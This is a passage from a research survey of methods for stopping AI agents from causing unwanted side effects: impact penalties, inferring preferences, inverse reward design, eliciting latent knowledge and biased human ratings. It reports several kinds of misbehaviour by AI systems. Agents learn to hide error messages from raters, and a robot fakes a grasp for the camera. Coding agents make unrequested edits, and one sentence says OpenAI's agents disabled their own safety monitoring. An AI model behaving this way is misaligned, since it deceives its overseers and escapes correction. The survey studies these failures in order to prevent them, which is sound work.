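where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward of kind i that the agent could go on to collect after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The goals need not be ones that anybody has. Breaking equipment makes many different goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals may also preserve what people want.

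Because of the vertical bars, the formula penalises gains in ability as much as losses. Krakovna and colleagues found a reason to penalise both when they gave an agent the option of disabling its own off switch. Under the inaction baseline, penalties that counted only losses allowed the agent to disable the switch, while penalties that counted every change prevented it. However, penalising every change also gives the agent less freedom to make useful changes.

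Early tests of the method used grid worlds with a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for building grey cells or removing red ones. The reward ignores green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed these cells relative to how they would have developed on their own. The method needed only one auxiliary reward, which came from a network that learned to compress the agent's view of the game into one number.

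| SafeLife task | Side effects, compared with the same algorithm without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Build cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a plain penalty on distance from the starting state caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility preservation agent in the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. In the third task, where the world changes by itself, the agent with the distance penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues also found that their attainable utility preservation agent became more cautious as they raised λ, and eventually stopped moving.

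These are the strongest results for an impact penalty in a large environment, but the scoring treats every disturbance of a green pattern as bad. The tasks contain no side effect that people would welcome, so the results cannot show whether the penalty would block one.

### The ability to do the next task

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects can matter because people may want something else done later in the same place. For example, if an agent breaks a vase, nobody can put flowers in it later. The paper's agent therefore earns a bonus for how well it could complete a future task drawn at random, where each task is to reach a particular state.

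On its own, the bonus brought back the sushi problem, because someone might later ask for the dish. The researchers therefore imagined a second agent that does nothing during the current task, and made the bonus for a future task depend on both agents being able to complete it. If the world has no randomness and the two agents need n and n′ steps, the task contributes the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. In the general form, d is the average of γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′), and it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The researchers' new contributions were the rationale and a proof that, without randomness, the baseline removes any incentive to interfere.

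In a puzzle where the agent could collect two coins faster by jamming boxes against walls, the agent using the exact method caused no side effects. Agents with no bonus, or with a bonus only for being able to return to the start, caused two per episode. With three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural-network approximation averaged about one side effect, while the other agents caused three. Krakovna and colleagues set β as high as they could while the agent still completed its task. A real designer could follow this rule, but could not repeat the earlier tuning, which relied on a hidden score.

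They also found a fault in the stepwise baseline. In their example, an agent leaves a house for a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the open door and the broken vase, so closing the door brings no reward. They therefore recommended comparing with inaction from the start of the task. However, several of the 2018 agents had put the rescued vase back on the belt under that baseline.

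In both cases the agent undoes an effect of its own action, but closing the door undoes an accident, while returning the vase to the belt undoes the task. Telling the two apart requires information about which effect people wanted, and neither baseline contains it. An accurate outcome-value model would give the broken vase a low score in both cases.

### Preferences implicit in the state of the world

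The robot's surroundings may already contain some of that information. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observed in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot usually arrives where people have been acting for some time. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, the people there have probably taken care to avoid it.

Their algorithm considers the reward functions that Alice, the person in the room, might have had. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways she could have acted that would have left the room as it is now. It then chooses the reward function under which the present state is most probable and adds it to the reward for the robot's task.

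Shah and colleagues' method showed its clearest advantage over impact penalties in a test with a toy train that stops unless someone supplies a battery. The robot's stated task was only to reach a door. Under relative reachability or a penalty on any departure from the starting state, the robot let the train stop, because using up a battery counted as a side effect. With Shah and colleagues' method, the robot found one battery missing and the train running, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the other battery. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, since someone who wanted to get rid of them would have left the same evidence. In an earlier test with a breakable train, the departure penalty led the robot to smash the train immediately so that its location would stop changing.

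The method fails when people have had no occasion to reveal a preference. In another room the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the fact that it was intact was not evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes she might have taken past the vase, and it went round the vase. More broadly, the method misses preferences for conditions that people need but did not create. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human action, so its presence is not evidence of a preference.

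### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, looked for evidence in the reward function itself. A designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and does not mention lava because the training map has none. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava when it meets some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead treats the reward as a clue to what the designer wanted on that map. They assume that

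P(stated reward | true reward, training map) ∝ exp(k × V)

where V is the expected true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces on the training map, and k reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. On a map without lava, a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so the stated reward cannot tell the robot which is right. The robot samples a number of plausible rewards and plans for the worst case among them, so it keeps off the lava.

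This worked well on test maps with 5% lava, even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It worked less well when a classifier sorted the terrain into known types and the designer based the reward on those types. The robot then had to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's output, but it could only use rewards that were weighted sums of the raw readings. This made it harder for the robot to judge how uncertain it should be.

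Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, and choosing one is much like choosing a baseline. Adding a constant to one candidate reward doesn't change which behaviour scores highest under it, but it can change which candidate counts as the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and found that the average experience on the training map worked best.

The robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, so it would also pass up what the researchers call "a giant pot of gold". Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that the method also assumes the stated reward was right for the training environment. If the training map contained vases and the designer forgot to mention them, the robot would have evidence that she did not mind them being broken.

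### What each method requires

An outcome-value model needs a large and varied set of human judgements, and raters who can recognise harm. The alternatives have other requirements instead.

| Method | What it needs that an outcome-value model does not | What it cannot determine |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalties | A baseline, and an estimate of what the agent could still do from each state | Whether anyone wants the change |
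| Preferences read from the state | A model of how the world works and of how people acted in it beforehand | Preferences that people never had occasion to act on |
| Inverse reward design | The training environment, and a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the truth | Whether an unfamiliar thing is good or bad |

Krakovna and colleagues argued in both papers that a built-in penalty would be more robust than learning from human feedback to avoid side effects. They reasoned that nobody knows how well an agent would generalise from the situations in which people had corrected it. This is a serious objection to outcome-value models, but they presented it as an expectation and did not test the two approaches against each other.

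Impact penalties have an advantage for the X-and-only-X problem, because nobody has to recognise the harm. Suppose an agent sends a user's private files to a stranger. The agent can no longer reach any state in which the stranger has not seen them, so relative reachability penalises the leak even if no designer had thought of leaks. But sending a report that the user asked for also makes some states permanently unreachable, and nothing in the formula makes the penalty for the leak larger. An outcome-value model could score the two very differently, provided its raters understood what the agent had sent.

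### Larger agents

Coding agents now routinely make unrequested changes. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and left behind unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, classifies 10.2% of misalignment episodes as the agent exceeding the developer's request, for example by treating a question as permission to edit code. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where an agent completes a harmless task but does damage along the way. These figures include both serious damage and clutter that some developers would not mind, so they are better evidence of excess change than of harm.

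Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They point out that the original method requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose the penalty weight λ, and offers no guarantee about how often things go wrong. In their version, several evaluators, which can be smaller language models, score both the proposed action and a cautious default such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between each evaluator's two scores. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ records whether the result was bad, α is the acceptable rate of bad results and η sets the step size. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward, and the violation rate stayed close to the target.

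But this version now depends on what people want, because something has to decide whether each result was bad. It also shares the original's fault of heavily penalising an action that every evaluator rates far above the default. It is used to choose among actions when the agent is in use, so it does not change what the agent learned in training.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that developers often train large language models with a penalty to keep their behaviour close to that of the pretrained version. This penalty limits change in the policy rather than in the world, so a model can still delete the wrong directory with an ordinary command.

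Recent work still uses reversibility, but in simpler forms. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) rates accidents by agents that operate computers on a scale from 0 to 100, where easily reversed disruption scores 50 and serious damage that is hard to reverse scores 100. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that block tool calls whose effects are hard to undo. It also describes a widely used protocol that lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive, though these labels are only advisory.

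A safeguard that works from predicted consequences depends on good predictions and on an agent that uses them well. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested this by giving agents forecasts of what their actions would do. The forecasts lowered one model's safety score by 3.4 points and raised another's by 2.6. When the forecasts constrained the second model's actions instead of just informing them, its safety score rose by 5.8 points, but its task-completion score fell by 4.7.

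*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage by permission rather than by the amount of change, counting any change the user did not authorise. It offers 201 tasks with automatic checks for such changes. This definition handles the eggs and the vase correctly, because the user has authorised breaking the eggs but not the vase. But someone must specify, for every task, which objects and fields the agent may alter and whether it may notify anyone, and a general penalty was meant to make that work unnecessary.

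## What the model can see of an outcome

An outcome-value model receives only a record of an outcome, such as a video, a log, a written description or another model's prediction. If the coffee robot breaks a vase in the hall and the only camera is in the kitchen, the video is the same as if the vase were intact, so both outcomes get the same score. For harms that leave no trace in the record, an outcome-value model is no better than a task classifier.

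Tyre's static labelling solves this problem for the raters but not for the model. A writer can state in a story that the robot broke the vase and hid the pieces, and raters will take that into account when they judge the outcome. But once an agent is in training, something such as a camera, a log or a second AI system has to describe what the agent did, and it may miss the hidden pieces.

### Effects outside the record

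In an early example from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched clips of a simulated robot and rewarded it for grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth, which was an easy fix once somebody had noticed the problem. The robot need not have intended to mislead anyone, since appearing to grasp the object earned the same reward as grasping it.

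In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out when training on partial records produces such behaviour. In their main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the agent may have skipped it, or tried, failed and discarded the error.

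Suppose a working installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0, and half of all attempts fail. A rater who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a hidden failure, so she values that log at −2.

| What the agent does | Average true value | Average value judged from the log |
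|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and discards errors | 2 | 4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 |

Training on her judgements favours discarding the errors. If she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two in three, she would rate an empty log below an error message, and the agent would do better to show its errors.

Suspicious raters can cause a different problem. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed messages, which the user dislikes. A rater who suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the installation will teach it to turn the messages on anyway. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and call the hidden errors deceptive inflation. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting describing last week's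 work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

They prove that at least one of these faults appears whenever partial records lead training to a worse policy. Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs its average value as the rater judges it from the record. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates outcomes and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Training looks for the highest J_obs. If it finds a policy with a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J, then E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger for the policy it finds. So either the rater overestimates more, which is deceptive inflation, or she underestimates less while the true value falls, which is overjustification.

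The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a record that depends only on what happened, and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula given what they believe. Lang and colleagues consider this model of raters optimistic. They also leave out records that the agent writes itself, although agents now commonly report on their own work. Writing the report gives an agent another way to improve the record without improving the outcome. This is a practical concern, since GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly at telling users what it had done.

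### Interpreting a rating by what the rater believed

Developers can still learn from ratings of partial records if they know what the rater thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with the robot hand. If a rater approves of a clip because she believes the robot has grasped the ball, her approval is evidence that grasping is good. Developers can then reward real grasps and give no credit for a hand that is merely in front of the ball.

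Lang and colleagues tested this correction on four versions of the installation tasks, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training chose the wrong action in all four, while the corrected method chose the best action in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to determine the right reward.

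A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has set errors to be discarded. The ratings therefore depend only on the average value of those two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function can greatly overvalue success with errors discarded and still fit the ratings perfectly, if it undervalues the other case enough to keep the average the same. Collecting more ratings of the same logs would not rule it out.

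The correction also requires the reward model to receive more information than the rater had. Lang and colleagues' rewards apply to the true sequence of events, including the discarded errors. An outcome-value model that receives only the rater's log would still have to give a hidden failure and a skipped installation the same score.

In practice nobody knows the probability a rater assigns to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré instead assume that people judge by a limited number of features, such as whether the robot has grasped the ball. Developers could then use a model with different features, provided that a linear formula can translate them into the rater's features in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained one, partly because researchers have found linear translations from the internal activity of pretrained models to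 concepts people recognise. This suggestion is preliminary, and their results are purely theoretical.

### Things the reward leaves out

Developers may also leave something out of a reward because they cannot measure it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens when a robot keeps optimising such a reward. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others. The reward rises with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and does not depend on the rest.

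Their example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four scores, and limited resources mean that the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the reward, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

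Suppose revenue and engagement each start with a score of 1 and the other two scores start at 7, for a total of 16, and no score can fall below 0. If the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20 when every score is 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at 0. Designers who checked early would have found the reward working well.

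Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. While an attribute is above that value, the robot can give up some of it for more reward. This may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable, so a second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. It assumes that, for any level of value the person chooses, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Optimising an incomplete reward then eventually brings true value down to that level or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The two also prove that if the assumption about the world fails, the robot can sometimes optimise an incomplete reward fully without this guaranteed loss.

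An outcome-value model has no fixed list of attributes, because raters can respond to anything in the record. But if nothing in the record reflects the community's well-being, the model omits it, just as the designers did. The damage depends on how freely the agent can trade one attribute for another. If better engagement also makes people better off, pursuing engagement protects some of their well-being. The theorem doesn't allow for this, because it assumes the agent can lower any attribute without changing the others.

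Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a gain in true value. Impact penalties attempt this, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge how hard it is to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The second is for people to keep revising the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. But the guarantee also requires that the person see the whole state of the world at each revision. People who can't see that well-being is falling won't know to add it to the reward.

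### Effects that come after scoring

The value of a program depends on what it will do when people run it, which happens mostly after the reward model has scored it. Tests cover a sample of inputs on particular machines, so they miss a program that behaves differently after a certain date. Developers could wait a month before assigning the score, but training may need millions of attempts, and some harms take longer than a month to appear.

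The alternative is to score a prediction. The outcome-value model, or another model that supplies its input, must then work out from the code what the program will do. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Developers can still analyse particular programs, and they could reject any they cannot analyse.

Even a complete analysis of the code would not be enough to predict the harm from a cube solver that sends out radio signals, because the harm depends on where people run it and who is listening. Forecasts in the 2026 tests of predictive guardrails had mixed results even on much simpler problems.

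Developers would normally train the predictor by comparing its predictions with later records, such as camera footage or logs. A predictor trained this way learns to predict what the records will contain, which can differ from what will happen.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this difference. In its example, an AI system operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A prediction model uses a camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and a search selects the actions whose predicted video scores best. The second model is a small outcome-value model whose record is a predicted video.

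The search may find a plan in which the diamond disappears while the camera still shows it. To predict that video correctly, the prediction model must somehow represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report such facts. If people had a reliable answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

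The obvious approach is to train a reporter, which answers questions using the prediction model's internal calculations. Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator reports, in human terms, what the prediction model has worked out. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training excludes such cases. If some labels are wrong, training favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

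When developers train an outcome-value model to predict people's ratings of videos or logs, they are training a human simulator on purpose. Tyre's written descriptions partly avoid this, because the rater is given the facts and doesn't have to infer them. But whatever describes a real outcome is a reporter, and it might describe what a person would have believed had happened.

Christiano and colleagues considered richer training data, in which one person operates the vault in ways meant to fool other people, then labels what really happened. Training on this data would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough observer who checks all hundred of the software weaknesses a human operator might use. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics unknown to humans.

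AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but training a network to use a fact may take much less computing power than training assistants to explain it. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but in the worst case it might contain nothing they could recognise as a diamond.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that will still work for systems far more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is. In 2021 they hoped to make significant progress within a year, but in 2024 Lang and colleagues still called the problem unsolved.

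A solution would also answer fewer questions than an outcome-value model needs answered. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to straightforward questions about the world, and place "How good are the consequences of this action?" well outside that limit. If a developer asked whether a cube solver sends radio signals, an honest reporter could tell her that it does. Asking whether the program does anything objectionable is much closer to the kind of question they exclude.

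For long-term consequences, Christiano and colleagues suggest that people judge only the next 24 hours. A person uses honest answers about whether she will be fed, safe and well to choose which possible version of herself tomorrow, or which other person, should make later decisions. That person then chooses another, and so on. The AI system acts on its prediction of what the last person in the chain would want, so nobody today would have to rate the distant future. But the method could fail if something changed a person's values without any visible sign within a day, such as an advertisement that eventually makes her devote her life to producing paperclips. The researchers propose checking what she would conclude in many other futures that look equally good to her today. In most of them she never sees the advertisement and has no special interest in paperclips. They do not yet know whether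 the check would work.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values depend on things they infer and cannot observe directly. For example, a person wants strangers she will never meet to actually be happy, not just to look happy in photographs.

In one thought experiment, an AI system learns what someone wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. If the pictures contain no sign of it, she ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. If some pictures show news reports of mass graves, she ranks those pictures low, and the system may learn that she wants such killings kept out of the news. Asking her to rank the system's actions instead would not solve this, because she cannot predict all their effects.

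An AI system could optimise what a person cares about instead of her impression of it, but Wentworth points out that the things she cares about are parts of her own model of the world, which may be wrong. For example, someone who wants ghosts to be happy has a preference that nothing in the world can satisfy. If the system uses her model, it may predict badly, and if it uses a better one, some of her values may no longer refer to anything. The pointers problem is to find which real things, if any, correspond to the objects in her model.

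Wentworth expects this to be possible in many cases. Trees, for example, form a repeated pattern that is useful for prediction, so even a very different kind of mind would probably recognise it. ARC similarly describes the core difficulty of ELK as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

A reward model's score may not measure what the model understands about an outcome. The model might represent the fact that an installation has failed and still give the empty log a high score, because it has learned that raters approve of empty logs. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* makes the same point about a perfect model of human evaluation, which would select options that look good to people whether or not they are good. One can object that language models already understand words such as "vase" and "happy" about as well as people do. The objection is strong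 for ordinary objects, and Yudkowsky's 2024 note makes a compatible point about predicting human values, but the objection addresses only what the model understands, not what its score measures.

### Informed oversight and worst-case performance

Both parts of Christiano's plan for the X-and-only-X problem, informed oversight and the worst-case techniques, use information about the agent itself as well as the record of an outcome. Christiano suggested that the agent could share part of its network with a system that generates explanations, to give the overseer insight into the agent's reasoning. The overseer might then find the plan for a radio transmitter without measuring any signals.

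This requires a trustworthy overseer more capable than the agent. Christiano hoped to build it in stages from copies of earlier trustworthy agents, so a failure at one stage could spread to all later ones.

The overseer must also be able to find out what the agent knows. Christiano and colleagues later gave reasons to doubt that it can, since explaining knowledge may take more work than acquiring it through training. They also warned that sharing parts of a network might favour the human simulator, which counts against Christiano's earlier suggestion.

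Informed oversight is best suited to detecting deliberate harm. If an agent's program crashes other software because the agent never considered how much memory the program would use, the agent's reasoning contains no plan to cause a crash. The overseer would have to predict the crash for itself, much as an outcome-value model would.

The worst-case techniques are for situations that training rarely or never produces, where an agent that has passed every inspection may still behave badly. Searching for such situations depends on informed oversight, because someone has to recognise the harm when it happens. Proving good behaviour requires an exact definition of bad behaviour, which again has to cover the endless list of possible Ys. Researchers who rely on knowledge of the agent's internals have to understand the network well enough to rule out behaviour they have never seen.

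Research from 2025 and 2026 offers partial substitutes for these steps. Lang and Forré's method would help developers learn more from a rater who misunderstands what she sees, but it wouldn't give her the insight into the agent that a stronger overseer would have. Overman and Bayati's penalty can use smaller models as evaluators, whereas Christiano's overseer is stronger than the agent. The penalty's target for the rate of bad results suits frequent, moderate harms, but a worst-case guarantee would have to rule out even a single catastrophic action.

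Oversight has also failed in more basic ways. For example, OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened their own safety monitoring. Even a highly capable overseer would need monitoring that the agent could not switch off.

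## Human judgements as training labels

Even raters who can see everything about an outcome can rate it wrongly, because people misremember, mispredict, and give high marks to things that are only useful for getting something else. Yudkowsky claimed in 2022 that raters make regular, predictable errors, in a passage that Tyre quotes near the start of *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. If so, a model that learns faithfully from human feedback will learn the errors too.

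### Errors that a good predictor learns

The argument is easiest to follow if a rating of outcome o is split into three parts:

rating = v(o) + b(o) + e

Here v(o) is the outcome's true value, b(o) is the error raters tend to share about it, and e is chance variation that averages zero. The predictor with the smallest average squared error outputs v(o) + b(o). A small network might miss a subtle shared error, but a larger one trained on more ratings will predict better partly by learning it. Yudkowsky called this a fact about "the territory, not the map", because the errors are in the raters' judgements and any sufficiently accurate predictor of their ratings will reproduce them.

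In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree, which was still unpleasant. Most of them chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. A reward model fitted to such choices would score the longer trial higher, and would correctly predict what most people choose.

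*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a talk by a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gives examples closer to AI training. People who don't know the facts may prefer an answer that sounds convincing over one that is true. Someone who wants to be rid of an addiction may still approve, in the moment, of an assistant that feeds it.

In the same passage, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that an AI which perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them. The point about errors doesn't depend on that claim. A reward model can be wrong in a regular way without being wrong enough to cause a catastrophe, which is what Tyre wanted Wentworth to explain.

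### Felt, remembered and predicted happiness

Wentworth began with everyday evidence that ratings are a poor guide to what people want. He cited a textbook on the psychology of well-being to show that different measures of happiness do not agree very well. How happy people say they are during an activity poorly matches how happy they expected to be and how happy they later remember being. People also give quite different answers when asked about enjoyment in the moment and about longer-term satisfaction. Wentworth wrote that queues might take up 95% of his time at a theme park but about 30% of his memory of the day. He also recalled that commuting affects happiness far more than people expect, while a bereavement or a crippling injury usually has less long-term effect than they expect.

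Wentworth recalled much of this from memory, and the theme-park figures are illustrative rather than measured. The cold-water experiment supports his point about memory, though it involved brief pain, not happiness over months or years. The most useful part of his evidence is the poor agreement between measures. When felt, remembered and predicted happiness differ, they can't all equal the value the labels are meant to capture, but the disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. Someone who treasures the memory of a roller coaster might reasonably call the day a success despite the queues.

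Tyre's static labelling relies heavily on raters' predictions, because a person who reads about a long commute has to imagine living with it. If Wentworth is right about commutes, raters would overrate a plan that moved everyone to a larger house an hour further from work.

Tyre replied that the model might not need a precise definition of happiness. He imagined giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of happy situations, such as picnics, camping trips and films with friends, along with near misses such as going camping and hating it. He thought the model might learn a concept of happiness from these with no important ambiguities left. He wouldn't mind if the concept included people who existed as computer simulations of human brains, but he would be horrified if it included figures that acted as if they were having fun without being conscious.

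Wentworth thought "happiness" might cover several separate things. He compared it to Alice asking Bob for a "flurgle", which might be a chair, a petunia or a volcano, since she isn't sure herself. Bob does not satisfy her by picking one of these. Tyre answered that training on so many examples is more like playing a million rounds of twenty questions than hearing one unexplained word. This is a good reply for any distinction the examples draw. But if some raters judge by how an experience felt and others by how it will be remembered, more examples labelled the same way will not settle which of the two the model should predict.

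### Means rated as ends

Even a rater who predicts everything correctly can mislead a reward model. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. An AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she prefers their taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want for what they lead to. It uses a three-state example to show how much damage a slight confusion between the two can do.

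The agent starts in a common state, where the true reward is 0. At each step it can stay or try to move, and an attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1, a penalty for getting through it. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M. After one step at the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

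Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. Suppose the learned reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, which it scores at +1 instead of −1 because people like to see the agent get there.

| What the agent does | Average true reward per step | Average learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps making round trips | 0.19 | 0.21 |
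| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Goes to the instrumental goal and stays | −1 | 1 |

The learned reward favours staying at the instrumental goal, which is the worst the agent can do under the true reward. An error of 2 points in one state, on a scale from −1 to 20, is enough to reverse the order.

The outcome depends on both the environment and the error. If ε is 1/15, a round trip takes 17 steps and earns an average learned reward of 1.24 per step, so the agent keeps going and the same error does no harm. With these rewards, the agent goes wrong only when ε is below 1/19. Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive: it has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and low-reward states that lead to higher reward and that the agent can visit as often as it likes.

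They also define a degree of confusion. Let r(s) be the true reward of state s and V(s) its value, meaning the reward that an ideal agent would go on to collect from there, relative to its long-run average. The learned reward is then, apart from its scale and zero point,

(1 − β)·r(s) + β·V(s)

where β is between 0 and 1. In the example with ε at 1/100, a β of just over 6% makes the agent stop at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum β, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible average reward if M is large enough and ε small enough.

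Ordinary reward learning can make β equal to 1. In one model of how raters choose between two clips, they add the reward collected during each clip to the value of the state in which it ends. The standard method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that they compare only the reward within the clips. Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state. The starting state contributes equally to both, so the raters' choice depends only on V at the two end states. Given unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the method learns V up to a constant and treats it as the reward. The agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is larger than about 1.08, even with ε at 1/15, where the smaller error was harmless. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

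This is a theorem about a three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues don't expect real reward models to fit their formula exactly. But they cite agents that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards in 2018. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and the trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in treatment practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the reward model scores each short success highly, the therapist could get more reward by repeating one-minute exercises than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming.

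If an outcome-value model scored each outcome only once, after the agent had finished, the agent would have no reason to linger. In the example with ε at 1/100, the terminal goal is worth 19.8 points more than the common state and the instrumental goal is worth 18.6 points more, so a single final score still puts the terminal goal first. The confusion would still matter if raters were too confident that the means would lead to the end. For example, they might give a program nearly full marks for passing its tests, which are only evidence that it will serve its users.

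Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, proposes fitting two functions to people's choices between clips, one for the reward collected during a clip and another for the value of its final state. The agent would be trained only on the first. This is meant to separate means from ends, and it depends on people choosing roughly as the method assumes.

### Why behaviour does not reveal values

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If a woman loses a game of chess, she may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Watching more of her games won't show which is true, because either explanation can fit all of them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this.

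They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her policy is π = p(R). An observer who knows π completely can predict everything she will do, but still has to work out which p and R produced it. Any R whatever will fit, because there is always a planner that turns it into π. Three of the possible explanations are absurd:

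- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

An agent that cannot rule out any reward function R has no safe policy, because for every policy there is some R under which its regret is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have.

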